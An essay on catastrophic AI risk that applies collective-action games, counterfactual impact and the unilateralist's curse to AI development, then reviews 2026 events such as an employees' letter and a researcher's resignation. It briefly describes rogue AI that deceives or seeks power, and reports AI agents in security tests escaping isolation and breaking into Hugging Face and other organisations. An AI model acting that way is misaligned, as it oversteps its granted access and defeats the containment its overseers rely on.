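# Individual action and international agreements on catastrophic AI risk: what one person can change, and why binding limits are hard to reach and enforce

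## The question, the actors and the basic ideas

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or loss of human control on a vast scale, through misuse, through accident, or because AI systems act against their makers' intent. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of it. Many of the people who run or advise those companies believe such systems could cause a catastrophe, but the companies keep building them. Economists and political scientists studied similar situations in fisheries, disease control, climate policy and nuclear weapons long before anyone applied their ideas to AI.

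### Routes to catastrophe, and the dispute over how likely they are

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes four routes to catastrophe. In malicious use, somebody deliberately uses a powerful system to cause mass harm, for example by having it help design a pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational accidents happen when a developer with poor safety habits leaks a dangerous model or fails to catch a fault in it. With rogue AI, people lose control of a system more capable than they are, because it pursues a flawed goal, seeks power or deceives them. Racing probably causes much of its harm through the other three routes, since a company in a hurry tests its models less and guards them less well.

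Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most pessimistic. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on their book's website, argues that pooling the world's talent in one project would not help because nobody has the technical ability to build superhuman AI safely. Hendrycks and colleagues call the risks serious but not insurmountable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

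No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to the field, warns that developers may be overconfident because the arguments for danger are complex and theoretical. That is fair, but such arguments are as easy to overrate as to underrate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will accept large sacrifices to reduce it, but at one in a hundred thousand they will worry more about the medicines and economic growth that a slowdown would delay.

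### Who sets the pace

Training a frontier model means building or improving it, while inference means running the finished model. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing work that trains or runs an AI system, counted in operations or in chips. This is expensive, so few companies build frontier models. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs the largest share of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The US and Chinese governments can subsidise these firms, regulate them or cut off their supplies.

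Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that this concentration leaves global cooperation on safety to "a few key decision-makers". Reis (2025) points out in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them, and argues that some AI workers therefore count as geopolitical actors. The number of important actors may also grow. According to *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 analysis from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, openly available models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months, which gives states that have no frontier developer access to very capable AI.

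Events in 2026 moved the subject into politics. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI security test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to Axios.

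### Three games

In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed. Suppose each of ten developers can give up 3 units of value to do safety work that benefits all ten by 1 unit each. Each developer's work then produces 10 units of value for the 3 given up, so the group gains most if all ten do it. The table shows the net result for one developer.

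| | No other contributes | Five others contribute | All nine others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| This developer contributes | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| This developer does not | 0 | 5 | 9 |

In every column the developer gains 2 units by not contributing. If all ten reason this way, they end with 0 each instead of 7. The economist Mancur Olson called this temptation free riding and linked it to group size. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises his argument, the incentive to contribute is strongest where a member's benefit exceeds the member's cost, and each member's share shrinks as the group grows. If a contribution costs *c* and its total benefit *B* is spread evenly over *n* members, the contributor gains only when *B/n* is greater than *c*. With ten developers, each contribution costs the contributor 3 and returns 1. If only three developers shared the same 10 units,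 each would get 3.3 and would gain by contributing even if the others did nothing.

Frontier AI has few developers, but everyone alive gains from safety, so each developer's share of the total benefit is tiny however few rivals it has. AI Safety Fundamentals makes the same point about harm, noting that a company that cuts corners to deploy first stands to collect all the gains while bearing a small fraction of the added risk. In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, the philosopher Amanda Askell considered why other industries sell fairly safe products despite a similar gap between private and public benefit. Her answer is that customers, liability law and regulation normally make safety profitable. She argues that responsible AI development becomes a collective action problem when those incentives are too weak, for instance because outsiders cannot tell a safe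 system from an unsafe one.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-party version. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this table, developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

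If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each. Blomquist and colleagues see this pattern between states, where a government hesitates to fund safety when it fears that a rival will put its own money into offensive AI or economic advantage.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The only payoff that has to change is the one for racing against a rival who holds back, which falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the winner of a careless race would suffer from the resulting disaster too.

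| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are now two stable outcomes, and both sides prefer the same one. Which one comes about depends on trust. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Holding back is better once *p* passes one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 1 for racing, so racing is better at every level of trust. Knowing a rival's plans therefore determines a player's best choice in the assurance game but makes no difference to it in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. This is one reason why verification, which lets parties find out whether the others comply, matters so much in arms control. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification can lead the players to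 hold back only if it comes with penalties that change the payoffs.

*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes how a change in payoffs would turn a prisoner's dilemma over the climate into a coordination problem, in which each nation prefers to do its part provided that most others have committed. It cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that such coordination is possible, and credits part of the treaty's success to the threat of trade restrictions against states outside it.

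People disagree about which table fits AI. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School, challenges the picture of a zero-sum contest between the United States and China, and an expert quoted in Computer Weekly warned that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. In the assurance game, talk of a race pushes *p* below one half and so brings the race about. Neither table covers a developer who thinks the danger is small and the benefits of fast progress are large. That developer would write 5, 5 in the lower right-hand corner and would face no dilemma.

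### Total effort, weakest link, single best effort

Safety from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce anyone else's. Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine to provide them, and the economist Scott Barrett organized his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around these differences. He explains them in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, using an asteroid, a disease and the climate as examples.

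Deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth would take a single best effort. One capable country would find it worth paying for the whole project, even if nobody else helped. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, adds that such goods can still be undersupplied, because each capable state would rather another one paid. Wiping out smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if the authorities there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease would still exist. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, since only the sum of emissions counts. Barrett considers it the hardest of the three to supply. When he wrote, even the United States and China each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem.

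De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, applied this way of thinking to AI. They argue that the difficulty of a given AI problem depends especially on how far individual interests diverge from those of the group, and on whether the outcome depends on one actor or some combination of many. Blomquist and colleagues give examples of each of Barrett's kinds. Common safety standards need total effort, with enough countries taking part that developers cannot move to a laxer one. Basic safeguards and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere. A breakthrough in a field such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as specified, would be a single best effort.

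How much one actor matters depends on the kind of good involved. For example, suppose five developers score 9, 9, 9, 8 and 2 out of ten for the care they take.

| Kind of good | What the world gets | At present | One careful developer goes from 9 to 10 | The careless developer goes from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum | 37 | 38 | 43 |
| Weakest link | The lowest value | 2 | 2 | 8 |
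| Single best effort | The highest value | 9 | 10 | 9 |

When safety depends on total effort, everyone's contribution adds a little, but when it depends on the least careful developer, further care by the others achieves nothing. A single developer can also matter a great deal when each one poses a separate risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If one of them is replaced by a developer with a 50% chance, the figure drops to about 46%, even though the other nine are as careful as before. Real developers are not independent, since they copy one another's methods and mistakes, but one much less careful developer still has a disproportionate effect. That developer may mean well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases a biological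 AI model, sincerely believing it will save lives. Even if other groups judge the release too dangerous and hold back, the least cautious group decides for all of them.

One advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody gains by free riding once everyone else has done their part. They are assurance games with many players, but people play them badly. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a standard laboratory version in which each of ten players picks an effort from 0 to 10 and the lowest choice lowers everyone's payoff. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, human groups settled at an average effort of about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds. Those games had small stakes, and governments can talk, sign agreements and inspect, so the results are better evidence that coordination can fail than that governments will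 fail at it.

Discovering safety methods, by contrast, depends on the single best effort. Once one laboratory finds a reliable way to control a powerful system, everybody can use it, even if a hundred other laboratories have failed to find one. But some safety research also makes systems more capable, so a company or a state may prefer to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues call this tension the "safety-capability paradox". A method also protects the world only where developers adopt it. If adopting it costs money or takes months, safety again becomes a weakest-link problem that depends on the least willing developer.

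Barrett's full scheme also includes mutual restraint, a category that fits limits on AI even better. Here countries provide the good by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied the scheme to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical work of making such AI safe as a single best effort, and classed avoiding a race, or any attempt to seize the benefits for one country, as mutual restraint. Mutual restraint requires little shared funding, but Barrett's table lists it as hard to enforce.

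Lowering catastrophic AI risk involves two problems. The first is what difference one person makes by discovering something, raising an alarm or changing a decision inside a company, compared with what would have happened without them. The second is getting every developer capable of causing a catastrophe to show restraint, including those that think the danger is exaggerated. No individual can bring that about, so it takes an agreement that companies and states will sign and whose terms they can check. Anyone who breaks the agreement must also lose more than they gain.

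## How to estimate the difference one person makes

A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. One can estimate this effect by multiplying the chance that the act changes some outcome, such as whether a law passes, by that outcome's effect on the risk, then subtracting whatever would have happened anyway.

People tend to get the subtraction wrong because they naturally claim a share of whatever their group achieves. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests that habit with an example in which rising water traps a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten others elsewhere. An equal share of the mine rescue is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without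 help, so if the fifth person joins them, ten people die needlessly. In another version, there are only four rescuers, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. An equal share of the mine rescue is now twenty-five lives, but if that person left to save the fifty, a hundred miners would die. Each of the four therefore makes a difference of a hundred lives, so individual effects need not add up to the group's total.

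In an invented example, a safety measure passes if enough people back it, and the unknown threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. If the measure passes, it cuts the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point. 400 people already back it. One more backer changes the outcome only if the threshold is exactly 401, because the measure would pass without them if the threshold were lower and fail even with them if it were higher. The chance of being decisive is therefore 1 in 1,000, which already excludes the cases where the extra backer makes no difference.

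- Reduction in risk: 1/1,000 × 1 percentage point = 0.001 percentage points
- Expected lives: 0.00001 × 8 billion people = 80,000

Expected lives are an average over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the extra backer changes nothing. In the remaining case, they lower everybody's risk by one percentage point, which saves 80 million expected lives, so the average is 80,000. This estimate depends on the guesses behind it. If the measure cuts the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the average falls to 800.

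A measure meant to reduce the risk can instead raise it, for instance by driving development to a less careful company. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the measure raises the risk by as much as it was meant to reduce it. One backer then saves an expected 0.6 × 80,000 − 0.4 × 80,000, or 16,000, lives. At a 50% chance the figure is zero, and above that the backer does harm on average. Redrafting the measure to cut the chance of harm from 40% to 30% would double the expected lives saved per backer to 32,000.

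Doubts this large are realistic. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd lists eleven priorities and warns that each "could easily make things worse rather than better". He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, under many views of AI. One of his priorities, independent testing of new models, seems useful both to people who want a pause and to people who want their own country to stay ahead.

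### Whether one contribution can matter

A common objection is that no single contribution makes a difference in a large group, so nobody has a reason to contribute. Shelly Kagan (2011) replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* that this objection conflates two mechanisms.

In what he calls triggering cases, most acts have no effect and one has a large effect. For example, a butcher who sells chickens from crates of 25 orders another crate only after every twenty-fifth sale. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order of 25 more, so buying one chicken increases the expected number ordered by one. More generally, if *n* people act and one of them triggers a harm *B*, each has a 1/*n* chance of triggering it, and the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. The worked example applies the same reasoning to a benefit.

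The other mechanism involves differences too small for anyone to notice. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches and a different person at each one. Each switch adds so little current that the victim cannot feel it, but together they cause terrible pain. The expected-value reply fails here because no single switch has any chance of making a noticeable difference. Parfit thinks that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, which would mean that each switch does harm. Kagan finds this hard to believe. Their dispute matters little for AI because the most important outcomes, such as whether a bill passes or a company releases a model, have thresholds.

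Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, challenges the reply in the triggering cases, where it looked strongest. He describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. The 18,001st sale would add 5,000 shirts, but given his sales history it will almost certainly never happen, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Someone who knew only the size of the increase might mistakenly give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering it. Budolfson concludes that the chance of being decisive depends much less on the number of people involved than on how far the current situation is from the tipping point.

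His objection applies to the invented measure, where the estimate depended mostly on the assumption that the thresholds were equally likely. Suppose instead that people familiar with the legislature expect a threshold of about 700, and that their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50.

| Information about the threshold | Others backing the measure | Chance that one more backer decides | Expected lives |
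|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 | 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Probably near 700 | 650 | About 1 in 200 | About 390,000 |
| Probably near 700 | 400 | About 1 in 7 billion | About 0.01 |

So better information can make one person's backing several times more valuable or nearly worthless. However, the bottom row holds only if we are very confident in the bell curve. If there is even a 1% chance that the experts are wrong and the threshold could be anywhere in the range, that possibility alone is worth 800 expected lives. Budolfson's examples are supply chains and power grids, which people can study month after month. Nobody has comparable records of how many engineers must object before an AI company delays a release.

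*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) raises a different objection to Parfit. It argues that if a buffer makes one person's act futile, the group has equally good reason not to act, so the verdicts for the individual and the group do not conflict. That seems right for a small group. With 400 backers and a threshold near 700, ten more people would be wasting their time too. But 300 more would have about an even chance of success, worth some 40 million expected lives, or more than 130,000 for each of them. Somebody who can bring in 300 others therefore has a large effect, even though each recruit alone has almost none. Parfit allows for this by asking people to consider whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to do so.

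Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can solve the problem of collective impact. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), her objection is that an act in these cases has either an extremely small chance of mattering or a chance of mattering only very slightly. Her own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky also thinks it is not enough to say that people should avoid taking part in a collective wrong. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she holds that a solution must first explain how a person's act could serve the outcome, and that other moral considerations can then build on that explanation.

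Whether a person ought to contribute is a separate question from how much their contribution changes. Parfit describes a case in which five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, although four would be enough. None of the five individually makes a difference, but together they save the miners. He concludes that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together do good. Someone who accepts this might sign a petition that is sure to succeed without them, but they would be mistaken to choose the petition over work that only they will do.

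### Tiny chances and vast stakes

Parfit (1981) argued in *Correspondence* that a tiny chance of affecting very many people can be worth acting on. He was answering two essays which claimed that even someone trying to do the most expected good should ignore very tiny chances. In his example, a voter in a large and closely divided American state had, on one estimate, a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Multiplying that chance by the 200 million Americans affected gives two, so voting was worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a benefit greater than half the burden of voting.

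Parfit also asked whether a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. In *Reasons and Persons* he added that a reactor has many components, there are many reactors, and each component could fail on any day. If engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance, they would soon have run the risk a million times. Likewise, if a thousand backers each dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive, a measure that needs their support will fail.

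Not everyone agrees that small chances should always count. Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, notes that even a walk carries some risk, and argues that people may properly ignore many small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a family of proposals for ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. They are attractive partly because they let strict moral rules work in a risky world. Without them, a rule against ever killing innocent people would seem to forbid driving, since every journey might kill someone.

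These proposals barely affect a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the survey of AI researchers suggests that many of them consider the catastrophe much likelier than that. The objection is stronger when someone multiplies a chance of one in many billions by the entire human population. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of a hundred, and it is just as hard to tell whether the act would help or harm. If the odds of helping are 51 to 49, a slight misjudgement reverses the sign of the expected benefit, and larger stakes make that mistake worse. A person in this position would do better to look for an action whose effect they can judge than to rely on the size of the stakes.

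### Replaceability and jobs at AI companies

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if this person had not. Suppose a safety researcher's work at an AI company would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, again worth 80,000 expected lives. If the next candidate would do 90% as well, hiring them instead would save 72,000 expected lives, so this researcher accounts for only 8,000 of the 80,000. The researcher must also subtract what they could have achieved in their next-best job. If that was 5,000 expected lives, taking the post adds 3,000. A full estimate would add back whatever the rejected candidate achieves elsewhere.

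The 90% is a guess, and it could be too high or too low. If suitable people are scarce, the company may leave the post empty for months, so the person who takes it makes more of a difference. The same is true if the job involves deciding whether a model is safe to release and the next candidate cares less about the answer. Other jobs may have dozens of applicants who would do much the same work.

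There is a long-running argument about whether people worried about catastrophe should work at frontier AI companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) sums up the view of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, as "it's complicated". The organisation says the answer depends on the role and the company, and that events between June 2023 and May 2024 had made it more worried about such jobs. It still says some roles might be among the best for reducing the risk. An earlier version of the guide listed advantages including the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, and the skills and contacts gained on the job.

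Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, is more enthusiastic. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that AI safety used to offer mostly theory and persuasion, but now has plenty of concrete work for people with many kinds of skills. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to check against the projects themselves. Company safety staff can also study unreleased models and may influence decisions before they become public.

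The argument against is that the same people speed up the race. Safety work can make a model more reliable and so easier to sell, and a respected safety team can help a company attract staff and investors and get lenient treatment from regulators. According to Koehler, the vast majority of roles at frontier companies probably hasten AI progress, including many roles outside research and engineering. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* accuses 80,000 Hours of running a job board that makes the companies look more careful than their conduct justifies, and says 80,000 Hours should warn job-seekers that they would be joining a harmful race.

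Replaceability complicates this charge. In another invented example, a safety post produces 100 units of benefit from research if the safety-minded candidate fills it, and 120 units of harm from faster development whoever fills it.

| Who fills the post | Benefit from safety work | Harm from faster development | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety-minded candidate | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| The next candidate | 90 | 120 | −30 |
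| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The post does more harm than good. But if the company would otherwise hire the next candidate, the safety-minded candidate improves matters by 10 units by accepting. If the company would otherwise leave the post empty, accepting makes things worse by 20 units. So two people can agree completely about how much harm the job does and still disagree about whether to take it, because they expect different things to happen if they refuse.

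The argument that "someone else would do it" is reasonable but easy to abuse. An engineer who uses it to excuse work that speeds up AI should apply the same discount to any good they claim to do in that job. If hundreds of safety-minded people reason this way, each may be right that refusing alone would change little, but the companies would struggle to replace all of them at once. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on reducing the risks, while more than 100,000 are speeding AI up. Someone who moves from the larger group to the smaller one therefore increases the safety workforce by a much larger percentage than they reduce the other. On these grounds, a job mainly aimed at making models more capable is the hardest to defend, and a safety job is worth taking mainly when the person can say what they would do differently from the next candidate.

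### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation changes again when several people could each take the same step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and judges independently whether an action would be good. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. The research team in the previous section that released a biological AI model against the judgement of its peers was in this position.

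The model is simple. Each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If a single person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues take an action whose true value is −1, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1. One person then gets it wrong about 16% of the time. The formula gives these results for larger groups:

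| People able to act alone | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the object is worth. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the model with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

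The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block something good. If every signatory must ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic government can stop it. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Requiring unanimity therefore protects the world from one government's rashness, but it also allows an overly cautious government to block a good agreement.

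Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The most obvious of their three ways to follow it is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail because people still disagree afterwards, because they don't know who else is in the same position, or because the information itself is dangerous. For example, a scientist who has found a way to make a deadlier virus cannot safely consult everyone who might find it too.

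Someone who must decide alone can instead correct their own estimate. Their decision to act matters only if everyone else has held back, so they should ask how good the action is likely to be given that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, good and bad actions are equally common and true values vary as much as the errors do. Each person should then act only if the apparent value exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that agents who reason this way suffer much less from the problem. Few people can calculate the threshold in a real case, because they know neither the number of others nor the spread of their errors, but it is clear enough that they should require a higher apparent value than if they were the only one who could act.

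The remaining method is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they cannot communicate, each can choose to act only if they think a majority would vote in favour. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

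Some historical cases count against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. They also suggest widening the vote, since many people outside the government would have wanted Ellsberg to publish.

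Who gets a vote matters a great deal in AI. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who think an action is harmful often never acquire the means to take it, so a vote among frontier developers would leave out most of those who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build. Similarly, an employee deciding whether to reveal a hidden danger has colleagues who chose to join the company and stay there, so their silence is weak evidence that silence is right. The employee can usually check their own judgement better by consulting a lawyer, a regulator or an independent expert before going public. Someone about to release a dangerous model has more reason than the employee to heed their peers' doubts, because nobody can recall the copies once others have them.

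## What individuals have changed so far

Employees of frontier AI companies have raised alarms alone and in groups, while outsiders have lobbied, protested and voted. It is usually clear what these people did and what happened next, but much less clear that their actions caused it, because other things were happening at the same time, above all the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The influence of the scientists and soldiers who tried to lower the risk of nuclear war is somewhat easier to judge, because historians have had decades to examine what they did.

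### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

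The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He also quotes a count from the first evening, when 546 people at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (about 2%) had signed. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

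A copy of the list saved the same day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so some probably thought signing was risky even though senior colleagues had signed.

A letter like this can help by showing people what others think. Google and OpenAI employees used the same idea earlier in 2026, in a letter about military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If the companies are in an assurance game, seeing their rivals' chief scientists on the same list should make them more confident that the others would hold back too. The increase should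 be small, because signing a request for tools is a much smaller commitment for a company than delaying a model.

The evidence that the letter changed anyone's behaviour is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to their employees' concerns. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its part in that breach a week before the letter appeared. The breach probably explains much of the letter's success too, since it gave employees a new reason to sign.

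The letter asked governments to support research on verifying AI development, which *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* traces back to 2020. Amodo, the hardware firm that wrote the paper, builds verification tools and would benefit from public money for them, but the projects it describes were under way before the letter. By November, the American and Chinese governments were still refusing to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reported.

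Nate Soares complained that the statement played down the danger. He argued that its wording treats AI mainly as something with great potential, when many experts see a substantial chance that it will destroy civilisation. The blogger replied that softer wording bought more signatures from more important people. An earlier letter offers some support for this. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies carried on. The 2026 signatories asked for far less and got two of those companies to endorse their statement. It is unknown whether the milder request will ever lead to a slowdown.

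One more signature on a list of 1,324 makes almost no difference. The people who drafted the text and recruited the first senior signatories had much more effect, because without them the others would have had nothing to sign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

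Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account. By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do.

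Others had made much the same argument before Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more famous scientist, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Since the argument was not new, most of the difference in attention must have had other causes. By September the public had turned against data centres, the Hugging Face attack had made the danger easier to picture, and colleagues still in their jobs were willing to confirm what Coxon said.

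Luck may have helped as well. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon is right. It also makes Coxon's contribution harder to judge, because if the audience was ready, another insider might have set off a similar reaction a few months later. His counterfactual effect would then be those few months of extra attention.

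Washington reacted quickly to the resignation, but much of the legislative work had started earlier. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind one bill, which would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. The timing fits, though Cruz and Bernie Sanders had already been drafting AI legislation separately, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already wanted to pass. Five days before Coxon resigned, the state legislators behind several AI safety laws had called the agents' behaviour a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors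 of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

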